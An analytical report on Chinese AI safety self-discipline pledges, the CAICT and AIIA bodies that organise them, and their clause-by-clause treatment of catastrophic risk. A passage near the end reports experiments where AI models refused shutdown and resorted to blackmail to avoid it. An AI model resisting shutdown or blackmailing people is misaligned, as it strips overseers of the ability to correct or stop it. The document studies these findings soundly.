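# Joint industry safety pledges and what Chinese AI companies say about risk

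## The pledges, the bodies behind them and the question about executives

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will build and release AI systems, such as what it will test for or what it will tell the public about a model's limits. No law requires the promise, and there is usually no penalty for breaking it. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes such commitments as a minimum that developers can agree on without waiting for regulation. In China the usual form is the self-discipline pledge (行业自律), in which competing companies sign a single text, usually at the invitation of an industry body with official backing. Chinese technology firms sign many of these. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) describes one on how AI agents (software that carries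 out tasks for a user) handle personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 28 other companies signed it, and the association behind it released a separate pact for app platforms at the same time.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed a six-point pledge called the AI Safety Commitments. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, rated it the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. Seven months earlier, Zhipu AI had been the only Chinese company to sign a comparable international document at a summit in Seoul. One possible explanation for the difference, among several, is that an officially backed joint pledge lets a company address the dangers of AI without any of its executives having to do so personally.

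The word "safety" in the pledge's title translates *anquan* (安全), which means both safety, in the sense of not causing harm, and security, in the sense of protection against attackers or threats to the state. Translators often use both English words. The English title of the pledge's 2025 revision, in the CAICT announcement that Secrss (2025) reposted, has "Security and Safety" where the Chinese has only *anquan*. A company that promises AI *anquan* could therefore be concerned with customer data leaks, answers that offend the censors, or catastrophic risks (harm on a very large scale, such as from AI-aided weapons of mass destruction or AI systems that escape human control). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also points out that "AI safety" is a contested idea everywhere.

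### Who issues the pledges

Four bodies come up again and again, and their memberships and staff overlap.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the central government ministry responsible for manufacturing, telecommunications and software. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT that works on technical standards and tests AI models. It also plays a central part in corporate safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

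The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) issued the December 2024 pledge. A group of institutions led by four central agencies, including MIIT, founded the alliance in October 2017 to help carry out the national AI plan (Luong and Arnold, *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, 2021). Most of its members are companies. By February 2026 it had 1,439 member organisations (SESEC, *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, 2026). CAICT serves as its secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general.

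The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the newest of the four. It is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, and its members again include CAICT. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and other countries have set up to study and test advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

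The Chinese pledges are formally industry promises, but a body under a government ministry helped produce them. A company that signs one knows that the state does not object to its contents.

### The pledges in order

- 21 May 2024: the UK government and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) with 16 companies. Signatories promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Zhipu was the only company from mainland China.
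- December 2024: AIIA issued the AI Safety Commitments with 17 signatories. Concordia AI dates them to 24 December. The policy database entry AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) shows 1 December, which is probably a placeholder for the month.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions announced CnAISDA at the AI summit in Paris. The list of Seoul signatories had also grown by then. UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official web page for the commitments, records additions up to 7 February 2025, and Concordia AI's newsletter for that quarter counts three Chinese firms.
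- 26 July 2025: CAICT and several partner institutions released a seven-point revision, the 2025 Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It went out under CnAISDA's name, with a new point on international cooperation and more on frontier risks, meaning those of the most advanced systems. DeepSeek did not sign this second round, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes.
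- Early February 2026: 13 Chinese companies signed AIIA commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. On 3 February, at the alliance's plenary meeting in Beijing, an MIIT official and Yu Xiaohui both called for stronger industry self-discipline.

### Why an executive might prefer to say nothing

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that the heads of Chinese AI companies avoid the largest questions, what AI is for and what limits it must obey, because they understand that the state answers them. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. When interviewers ask Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, why the company builds humanoids, he usually replies that they make money. Yaqiu Wang attributes this reticence to experience, most famously that of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

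On 24 October 2020 Ma told a Shanghai audience that included senior financial regulators that their rules were stifling innovation and that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. Ma's payments and lending company, Ant Group, was days away from a record $37 billion share listing, which the Shanghai stock exchange suspended on 3 November. *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) traced the suspension to the speech through interviews with anonymous officials, executives and investors. People close to Ma had suggested softening the remarks beforehand, but Ma had refused. Ma then disappeared from public view (Fortune, 2025) and gave up control of Ant in 2023. That July the authorities fined the company nearly $1 billion, according to *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma sees AI future for Ant Group* (Deccan Herald).

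The regulators did have reasons of their own. *Billionaire Jack Ma Pays High Price for Challenging Regulators* (2020), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, cites sources close to them who said that Ant's lending business was dangerously indebted and that tighter rules were already in draft. By this account, the speech made officials rush to finish the draft and toughen parts of it. Those are still serious consequences for a speech, but they are weaker evidence that executives who speak out lose their companies.

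Ma's speech also differed from a warning about AI because Ma attacked regulators to their faces. An executive who said that AI might escape human control would be attacking nobody, and senior officials have said alarming things about AI themselves. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a stock phrase for a probable danger that people neglect. None of Wang's examples is a business leader who got into trouble for warning about catastrophe. The authorities barred the executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country, but those executives were under investigation over a sale to Meta. The closest case is that of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended Lao's account after Lao criticised data surveillance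 and a national cyber identification system.

If executives take a risk by issuing a warning, it probably lies in what the warning implies. Someone who says that a technology could kill a great many people invites questions about whether companies should slow down or whether the government has set the right limits. Answering either question means commenting on matters that Wang assigns to the state, and a founder cannot easily predict how officials will react, so staying silent is much safer.

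### The hypothesis and what should follow from it

A joint pledge would avoid this problem. Many companies sign one text, an official think tank, CAICT, backs it, and no individual is its author. If someone in government later dislikes a sentence about uncontrollable AI, the complaint goes to CAICT before it goes to any founder. The hypothesis is that joint pledges protect executives by letting companies address AI risk without linking the words to a named individual. This is a conjecture about motive. No signatory is known to have given it as a reason for signing, so any support has to come from the pattern of what companies and officials do. If the hypothesis is true, four things should hold.

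1. The pledges omit executives' names where comparable statements elsewhere carry them. The list under the December 2024 text consists of registered company names and nothing else. That proves little by itself, because the signatories in Seoul were companies too. A fair comparison also has to take in the speeches, quotations and personal signatures that surround each document.

2. The pledge goes further on risk than the signatories' executives go when they speak alone. Without a gap in this direction the idea fails, since a founder who already talks about catastrophe in interviews has no need of cover.

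3. Follow-up reporting avoids singling out companies. People in the industry know who runs DeepSeek, so a public finding that DeepSeek had skipped its safety tests would embarrass Liang Wenfeng almost as much as a careless quotation would. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked the signatories to send in details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. What counts is whether CAICT then published the answers company by company.

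4. Companies hesitate to sign pledges that lack official backing at home. The protection comes from the ministry behind the text, and a British and South Korean document offers none. Zhipu's lone signature in Seoul fits this well, all the more because, as Singer reports, the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. The two Chinese firms that joined later fit it less well.

### Other reasons to sign

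Companies could behave in much the same way for reasons unrelated to shielding anyone, and a single company may have several reasons at once.

Companies that signed AIIA's pledge may be showing loyalty to policy. Luong and Arnold found that Chinese leaders use industry alliances to unify private companies around the Communist Party's objectives, unlike leaders of other countries that have such alliances. The state also distributes subsidies through AIIA competitions, which gives start-ups a reason to stay on good terms. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) interprets the December pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first and needs industry's cooperation. As evidence, it notes that 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed to government standards that require developers to screen their models, above all for breaches of "core socialist values". If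 this account is right, companies would sign AIIA's pledge and pass over Seoul's whether or not their executives felt exposed, so their reluctance to sign Seoul's does not show whether loyalty or protection motivated them.

Commercial reputation may also be a reason companies sign, especially those with customers abroad. The English version of the 2025 Framework says self-discipline helps win the trust of "the international community", while the corresponding Chinese sentence mentions only the trust of society (社会信任). Somebody evidently chose the English wording with foreign readers in mind. But a company that signs to impress foreigners should also be glad to sign the Seoul commitments and should want follow-up reports to name and praise it, so anonymous reports would count against this explanation.

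Companies might also sign the 2024 pledge to prepare for regulation. AIIA working groups drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and according to Singer their recommendations became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that knew this might treat the 2024 text as an early draft of the law and sign it to get a head start on compliance or a say in the wording. This motive would also favour the AIIA pledge over the Seoul commitments, but it gives executives no particular reason to keep quiet.

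Low concern is the hardest alternative to distinguish from the protection hypothesis. Executives may say little about catastrophe because they do not expect one, or because they have more pressing things to do. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 analysis, motivation to address catastrophic risks may be limited in China, as it is elsewhere, and the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth through AI. Public silence fits both explanations, but the difference should show in what companies are willing to sign. Worried executives would want the joint text to be frank about the danger, since they can safely be frank there, while unworried ones would be content with a pledge about data protection and routine testing. If the pledge is bland and the executives are silent, low concern is the simpler explanation.

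## How the industry alliance convenes and issues a joint pledge

AIIA presents itself as dominated by companies, and Luong and Arnold counted 511 companies among the 567 members on its list in March 2020. But government agencies created the alliance, a ministry think tank runs its office, and officials address its meetings. If a joint pledge is safe to sign because it has official backing, it matters how the state and the companies divide the work.

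### Who runs the alliance

Four state bodies supervised the alliance's founding on 13 October 2017, according to Wang Yuntao's *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, a slide presentation from the alliance's first months. They were MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator). New America's *Translation* (2019), which relies on the alliance's website, instead credits the founding to a group of institutions led by CAICT. Both accounts can be true. Several ministries wanted the alliance, and CAICT leads it in practice, according to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024).

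The organisation chart in Wang Yuntao's slides has a general meeting of members and a council at the top, then a steering committee and a secretariat, then ten working groups on subjects such as security, standards and policy. The alliance had 241 members in November 2017 and reported 630 by the time Luong and Arnold studied it. In a body that large, whoever runs the office between meetings has a lot of influence over what the members discuss.

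CAICT calls itself AIIA's secretariat unit (秘书处单位) in its announcement of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). So the alliance is a separate membership organisation, and CAICT is its permanent staff. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of foreign AI safety institutes, describes CAICT as leading and managing AIIA. AI Frontiers calls AIIA "a part of CAICT", which is formally wrong but a fair description of how the two work day to day. Wang Yuntao's slides, for example, list both organisations under the speaker's name, give a CAICT email address and end with the words "CAICT + AIIA". An MIIT testing laboratory inside CAICT has its website on AIIA's domain.

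Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, is the most senior person with a post in both. SESEC reports that Wang Jiangping, who chairs AIIA's strategic committee, is a former vice minister of MIIT. At the plenary meeting in Wuhan on 9 April 2026, a serving deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department gave the keynote speech and set out five priorities for the ministry, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026).

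The state also has a larger share of the leading positions than of the membership as a whole. Luong and Arnold found that state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair seats in 2020, compared with 19 percent of the seats one tier down and 9 percent of ordinary memberships. They concluded that AIIA's activities probably follow the government's priorities when these differ from industry's. They also cautioned that state-owned companies do not obey every government instruction, and the vice-chairs included Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies with their own interests.

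### Self-discipline before 2024

Chinese state media demanded self-discipline from technology companies before AIIA issued any pledge. Sheehan gives the example of Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company ByteDance, told the business magazine Caijing that the app simply matched people with what interested them. He said the company should not try to instil values in anyone and rejected the idea that Toutiao needed an editor-in-chief. That same month the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial rebutting these statements without naming the app. In September 2017 its website ran articles attacking recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and the last one called on companies to exercise self-discipline.

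Regulators then summoned Toutiao's managers, and in April 2018 CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, a joke-sharing service. Afterwards, Zhang apologised publicly and promised to bring the company's algorithms closer to national values.

Zhang's case is in one respect better evidence than Jack Ma's that executives have reason to avoid speaking alone, because Ma was attacking regulators while Zhang was explaining his company's philosophy to a magazine. It also shows a founder making a promise without a joint text to stand behind, apologising in his own name and under pressure. But Toutiao had real faults, including misleading medical advertisements, and officials objected most to an algorithm taking over the choice of news. They might well have acted against the app even if Zhang had never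 given the interview.

On 31 May 2019, AIIA published a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline, in 18 articles, and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. Most of it was general, with articles on fairness, privacy and transparency, but one article asked signatories to ensure that people could promptly take over an AI system to avoid the effects of losing control of it. The last article made AIIA responsible for "formulating, revising, and interpreting" the pledge, in New America's translation, so a company that signed would have let the alliance decide what the pledge meant. An executive might dislike giving up that control, or might welcome being able to refer awkward questions about the wording to the alliance.

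A more specialised pledge resulted from a request by the regulator. Sheehan reports that in early 2019 CAC asked AIIA to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee to study AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee chose to work on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) and the automatic detection of illegal content, and it held workshops with academics and the big platform companies.

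The committee drafted a self-discipline pledge for recommendation algorithms, in which companies would promise to protect users' data, respect their right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements, and by 2020 AIIA offered a certificate based on them for news recommendation systems. For deepfakes, the committee mostly gathered information, asking companies for descriptions of software that could create or detect them.

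### Do AIIA pledges foreshadow regulation?

Binding rules on both subjects came soon afterwards. CAC published its draft regulation on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and the final version that December. The regulation on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated content, followed in November 2022. Singer calls the AIIA working groups' recommendations the foundation of both regulations and concludes that AIIA tends to get involved in a subject before it is regulated. The general pledge of May 2019 mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor deepfakes, so the evidence for this claim has to come from the work of CAC's committee.

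Sheehan, who traced the regulations in much more detail, is more cautious. In Sheehan's account, the committee gave CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out possible rules, and gave outsiders a preview of those rules. This is a smaller role than providing a foundation, and the chronology supports Sheehan's reading.

CAC had picked the subjects before AIIA drafted anything. The pledge came before the regulation because the regulator was already interested, so the pledge was a useful sign of what was coming, but its timing doesn't show that it shaped the regulation. CAC was also making rules while the committee was still at work. In November 2019 CAC banned the use of deep learning to spread fake news, and in December it issued rules on online content that already required platforms to respect users' right to choose, much as the committee's pledge did.

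Much of the final regulations also had nothing to do with AIIA. CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. One article of the algorithm regulation protects workers who get their orders from an app. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that this protection went back to a 2020 magazine exposé about delivery riders. China's antitrust authority probably insisted on another provision, against using algorithms for unfair competition.

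How far the 2019 precedent applies to the December 2024 pledge depends on who wanted the pledge. In 2019, the agency that asked for the work later wrote the rules. Singer says MIIT backed the 2024 text, but MIIT only co-signed the final versions of both regulations and did not lead the drafting of either. However, Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the 2019 committee, went on to head AIIA's Safety and Security Governance Committee. The alliance founded that committee in September 2023, and its tasks include supporting policymaking. A company could reasonably expect the committee's ideas to reach the people who write rules.

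One example from another body suggests that the pledge's ideas might not all survive in regulation. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published guidance on generative AI that encouraged companies to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication by AI systems. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that when the committee began turning the guidance into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft left that language out. A company that signed AIIA's pledge to get ahead of regulation may therefore have been right to expect rules on routine testing but wrong to expect them on catastrophic risks.

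### From draft to launch

Singer says that AIIA led the work on the 2024 pledge and CAICT announced it, but does not say who wrote the text or how the companies came to sign. The process may have followed the pattern of AIIA's earlier projects. AIIA tends to work through committees and working groups that it organises jointly with CAICT, and it recruits participants by open call. In October 2023, for instance, it published a notice seeking the first members for a project on aligning AI with human values.

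The pledge's most likely forerunner dates from March 2024, when CAICT and Concordia AI, working through Shi Lin's committee, asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks. They were looking for practices such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights from theft, and policies like those of Anthropic and OpenAI that tie precautions to risk thresholds. The pledge, issued nine months later, also includes red-teaming but has no such thresholds. Some of its material probably came from this exercise, but its wording is also close enough to the Seoul commitments that Singer thinks they directly inspired it. Concordia AI's newsletter praised the pledge, but Concordia AI had worked with CAICT on the same subject that year, so the praise may not be independent.

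The launch of the 2025 Framework is better documented. Yu Xiaohui led the presentation at the Shanghai conference, alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last of these also sits under MIIT (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). A vice mayor of Shanghai and the director of a centre under the economic planning agency spoke at the same session. CAICT's account of the event names several officials and four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but no company executive.

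The opening paragraph also changed. In the 2024 version, which AGORA reproduces, an unspecified "we" launches the commitments, with a list of companies below. In the 2025 version, the members of CnAISDA, which are research institutions, launch them, and the text names CAICT as the body leading the initiative. This moves authorship a step further from the companies, which would be consistent with an effort to shield them. A simpler explanation is that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, as Singer and colleagues found, so a document meant for foreign readers would naturally go out under its name.

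### What companies gain and whether they can refuse

Companies have good reasons to maintain ties with AIIA whatever they think of a particular pledge. Sheehan writes that its certificates give companies a sense of where regulation is heading and help them sell products to government buyers, though they do not fully protect them from the law. Experts interviewed for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* similarly said that companies enter CAICT's model tests largely because they can show customers a good score. By March 2024 CAICT had tested more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. All four signed the pledge that December (MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology). Companies risked little embarrassment, at least at first, because CAICT reported the scores anonymously when it ran its new safety benchmark on eight models in early 2024.

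Small companies can also benefit financially from the alliance. iDeepWise, which won AIIA's medical AI competition in 2018, received a prize of 500,000 yuan, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and an investment of 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund, about $4 million in all. Luong and Arnold think sums like these could decide the fate of an early-stage company, though they would make no difference to Alibaba.

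The same benefits could make it expensive to refuse an invitation, even when the law leaves companies free to do so. Luong and Arnold report that companies in Hangzhou must take part in the local technology alliance to qualify for certain research subsidies, and that Wuhan reserves some of its AI investment subsidies for projects with alliance participation. Both schemes are local, and neither requires a company to sign a pledge.

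The list of signatories gives mixed evidence about how free the companies were to refuse. Two of the 17, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, belong to state-owned groups in an industry that MIIT oversees, and they probably had little room to turn down a text that MIIT supported. At least six signatories had held vice-chair seats in AIIA in 2019 or 2020: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, the security company 360 and China Mobile. They had helped govern the alliance, so they seem unlikely to have signed under pressure from it.

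Some important companies are missing from the first 17 signatories, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, two start-ups that build large models. AIIA is unlikely to have overlooked Moonshot, since Singer ranks it with DeepSeek among the Chinese developers whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1. ZTE, the telecoms equipment maker, is also absent, even though it too had been an AIIA vice-chair. Any of these companies may have declined, AIIA may not have asked them, or their lawyers may have been slow. Their absence shows that having a prominent model or a seat among AIIA's leaders did not guarantee that a company would sign. The heading above the names calls them the first companies to sign, so a reluctant company could stay off the list without having to refuse.

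### Ordered, approved or tolerated

Calling the pledge officially sanctioned could mean that the state ordered companies to sign it, approved of their signing, or merely allowed it. The evidence points to more than permission, because CAICT led the work and wrote in its July 2025 announcement that China "actively promotes" (积极推动) voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies.

An order is harder to rule out, because officials can give one privately, but the known orders look different. CAC summoned Toutiao's managers and blocked its app. In early 2019 it ordered AIIA to set up a committee, but did not oblige any company to sign what the committee wrote. Neither Singer nor CAICT describes an instruction to companies to sign the 2024 text, and a general instruction would make Moonshot's absence hard to explain.

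The evidence therefore points to unusually active approval, since the approving side also organised the pledge. The pledge was legally voluntary, but the request came from an institution that tests the companies' models and helps develop government policy, so a company would want a good reason before refusing.

The protection this approval gives an executive is less certain. Singer describes the official backing as implicit, and MIIT's name is not on the document. MIIT also does not speak for every agency that can punish a technology company. CAC, which had Toutiao's downloads blocked, helped supervise AIIA's founding, but Singer does not list it among the 2024 pledge's supporters.

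## What the alliance's texts say about risk, clause by clause

If joint pledges let companies address the dangers of AI without exposing their executives, the dangers should appear in the pledges. The December 2024 text has a preamble and six commitments, each a short paragraph. The AGORA database has an unofficial English copy, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The 2025 revision, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), is available in Chinese and English. Its first five commitments are unchanged, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on the Shanghai conference where CAICT presented the revision. The 2025 Chinese text is therefore a good guide to what those five commitments mean in both versions. In a few places, it differs significantly from the English.

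In the preamble, the companies acknowledge that AI brings "unpredictable risks" but give no example. They promise to use safety measures to support development, to keep AI centred on people and to accept the oversight of "all stakeholders". A breach of this part would be hard to show because the stakeholders get no right to inspect anything.

### The first five commitments

Commitment I is about organisation and mentions no particular harm. Each company promises to put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a team to assess risks, take suitable precautions when it releases a model openly, and manage risks from development through to deployment. A company with no such team would clearly be in breach, but companies don't have to disclose who is in charge.

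Companies also promise to define "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese (符合实际需求的安全风险基线) is closer to "baselines that suit practical needs", which gives a company even more freedom. A baseline here is a minimum standard that the company chooses for itself, and it could include a risk threshold. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, uses the same word, 基线, for part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. By CAICT's account, the framework allows OpenAI to deploy only models of medium risk or lower. But a Chinese signatory could just as well set a baseline only for data leaks. The Chinese signatories also don't promise to hold back a model that falls short of the baseline, which the Seoul signatories did promise for the extreme case.

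Commitment II is easier to break. Companies promise to test their models before releasing or updating them. The English text says "rigorously test", while the Chinese specifies red-team testing (红队测试). A company would break this commitment if it released a model without any red-teaming, but not if it red-teamed the model, found something alarming and released it anyway.

Under this paragraph, tests of large models should concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Customers use models in these fields, so the obvious harm is a bad answer, such as wrong medical advice or an unfair lending decision. Nothing in the paragraph would lead a tester to check whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

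CAICT's 2026 report suggests that testing in practice had a similar emphasis. In its survey of industry practice, CAICT presents AIIA's safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for models, as work on content safety. Its examples of testing for dangerous capabilities come from the Frontier Model Forum, which four American companies founded, and METR, an American research organisation. Its examples of methods for detecting deceptive models come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo Research and other foreign groups. Chinese companies may run such tests without publicising them, but CAICT had been collecting the signatories' safety practices since March 2025 and could probably have included a Chinese example if it had one.

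Commitments III and IV cover attacks on AI systems and leaks from them. Commitment III requires companies to watch for data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. Companies must also encrypt operational data and restrict access to trade secrets, private information and files that users upload.

The English version of Commitment III also includes a promise to "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models". In the Chinese, this phrase is part of the sentence about trade secrets, privacy and uploaded files, and it means that the model must not leak such information. Read alone, the English could be mistaken for a promise about dangerous behaviour or censorship.

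Commitment IV covers the hardware and software that AI systems run on. Companies promise regular penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break in, and an emergency plan that sets out who is responsible for what. A company with no tests or no plan would be in breach. Companies also promise to "report" the weaknesses they find, but the text does not specify to whom.

Both commitments cover attacks on AI systems but not the use of AI to attack something else. They also leave out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. In March 2024, CAICT and Concordia AI had asked for examples of how to protect weights, so the omission is probably not due to ignorance of the problem.

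Commitment V covers transparency and is easier for outsiders to check than the others. Companies promise to disclose their safety measures, explain a model's capabilities and limits, and inform the public of potential risks. A company that published nothing would be in breach. But companies can disclose risks in a service agreement and choose which ones to include, so a line in the terms of use warning that answers may contain errors would arguably be enough.

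### "Uncontrollable elements"

The sixth commitment, on frontier research, comes closest to catastrophic risk. In the 2024 version, companies promise to assess the risks of cutting-edge applications, namely embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines) and agents built on large models. The risks to be assessed include "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". Companies also promise to share their findings with the public and to develop AI that helps with society's problems.

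"Uncontrollable elements" could refer to an AI system that resists its operators, a warehouse robot that fails to stop when someone presses the stop button, or any behaviour that engineers cannot predict. The phrase comes directly after bias and discrimination, which are everyday problems, so one of the two milder readings seems more likely. It is also an English translation, so the exact wording is limited evidence of the intended meaning.

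However the phrase is read, companies promise only to assess these risks under Commitment VI. A company would break the promise by not doing the research or by hiding the results. A company that found its agent was uncontrollable, published the finding and sold the agent anyway would still have kept it.

AIIA's 2019 draft was blunter. Its article on prompt human takeover was a promise to be able to act, and neither the 2024 pledge nor its revision contains a similar promise.

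### What changed in July 2025

The revision made only small changes to the English of the first five commitments. For example, "safety" often became "security and safety", and the "database" that users upload became a "knowledge base". The substantive changes are in the new preamble and the last two commitments.

Commitment VI no longer includes the sentence about agents and robots, and it no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements", bias or discrimination. Companies now promise to study the risk that people will misuse AI systems in "frontier fields" and to prevent potential misuse in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景). The official English version uses "abuse" for 滥用, but "misuse" is the usual term in discussions of AI risk. The commitment's title now also includes a promise to prevent safety risks in frontier fields.

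In 2024 companies promised only to assess frontier risks. The new wording is stronger because they now also promise to prevent some of them, although the Chinese verb 防范 can mean simply "guard against". But the revised text no longer gives examples of frontier risks and, as Concordia AI points out, leaves them undefined. This weakens the pledge, because a company facing a complaint could reply that the scenario in question was not high-risk.

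At the launch of the revision, Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The drafters therefore probably had weapons in mind when they wrote about high-risk scenarios, although the companies' promise is vaguer than Yu's warning.

Commitment VII is new. Companies promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety and to exchange experience in identifying, assessing and controlling risks. They also promise public education and skills training, partly to narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not. The commitment does not mention harm from AI systems themselves, and a company could probably satisfy it with one conference talk and one training course.

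It is also unclear whether the 2025 wording replaced the earlier wording for companies that had already signed. In its July 2025 announcement, CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the new Framework into practice. But its January 2026 report gives the number of signatories to the 2024 pledge, by then 22, and describes companies' disclosures under that pledge's six headings. All it says about the Framework is that CAICT led the release and that the text consolidated agreement on international cooperation and frontier risks. The promise to study "uncontrollable elements" may therefore still apply to companies that signed in 2024, even though the newer text omits it.

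### Catastrophic risks in the two texts

The table below shows how each text treats the main catastrophic risks. A risk is "named" if the text mentions it directly and "implied" if the text has a phrase that would naturally cover it and is more specific than a general reference to frontier risks. General references do not count because they could cover almost anything. Cyberattack has two rows because the texts treat attacks on AI systems very differently from attacks that use AI.

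| Risk | AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | 2025 Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Absent | Implied: misuse in high-risk scenarios |
| Cyberattack with the help of AI | Absent | Implied: misuse in high-risk scenarios |
| Cyberattack on AI systems | Named: data poisoning, penetration tests | Named: same wording |
| Loss of control | Implied: "uncontrollable elements" | Absent |
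| Deception by models | Absent | Absent |

The only danger either text names directly is an attack on the companies' own systems, which is a familiar business risk. The revision added misuse and removed the wording closest to loss of control. Both changes come from a single sentence in Commitment VI. The marks for weapons and AI-aided cyberattack depend on reading "high-risk scenarios" generously.

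CAICT writes about these dangers far more openly elsewhere. Its 2026 report describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite instructions to allow it, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time. CAICT mentions AI-aided biochemical weapons as an event whose probability companies would struggle to calculate. In the closing pages, it warns that future AI might surpass human intelligence, and that it is highly uncertain whether such AI would act in line with humanity's core interests.

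AIIA's technical work has moved in the same direction. The alliance presented a new version of its safety benchmark at its February 2026 plenary (SESEC, 2026). According to Concordia AI, the new version has a frontier safety category that includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of this list, and it was unclear when the rest would follow.

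This contrast fits poorly with the protection hypothesis, because the frankest passages are in a report that CAICT published under its own name, not in the joint text. The contrast could also be explained without assuming that the pledge protects anyone. Companies may be glad to leave the subject to CAICT, which would give executives even more distance from it than a joint pledge does, or they may not think it important enough to make promises about.

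Companies do not seem to mind being associated with CAICT's franker language, though. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, among others, for guidance, support and help with the report, and all four signed the 2024 pledge. An acknowledgement doesn't mean that a company agreed with every page, but it suggests that these companies did not have to avoid the subjects of shutdown refusal and biochemical weapons.

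### Why the wording may have changed

When CAICT announced the 2025 Framework, it mentioned the additions but not the deletions. Any explanation for the deletions is therefore a guess, though several are plausible.

The drafters may just have wanted fewer examples. They removed the whole sentence, including bias and discrimination, which are not taboo subjects. A list of particular technologies also dates quickly, and agents got their own pledge about six months later. But there is no sign that AIIA had already planned that pledge in July 2025, and wanting fewer examples would not explain why the drafters added misuse.

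Another possible explanation is a shift in priorities. In the 2026 report, CAICT says that AI governance around the world has moved from broad, large-scale risks towards the safety problems that hold back industry. An institution with that view might well drop a speculative phrase about uncontrollable systems. But misuse in high-risk scenarios is also a large-scale risk, at least if it means weapons, so a shift in priorities would explain only half of the change.

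The drafters may also have had foreign governments in mind. Many governments worry about terrorists using AI, and a company can promise to guard against them without suggesting that its own product might act against people. This explanation would fit CnAISDA's role abroad, the new commitment on international cooperation, and Yu's remarks about weapons, but nobody involved has given it as the reason.

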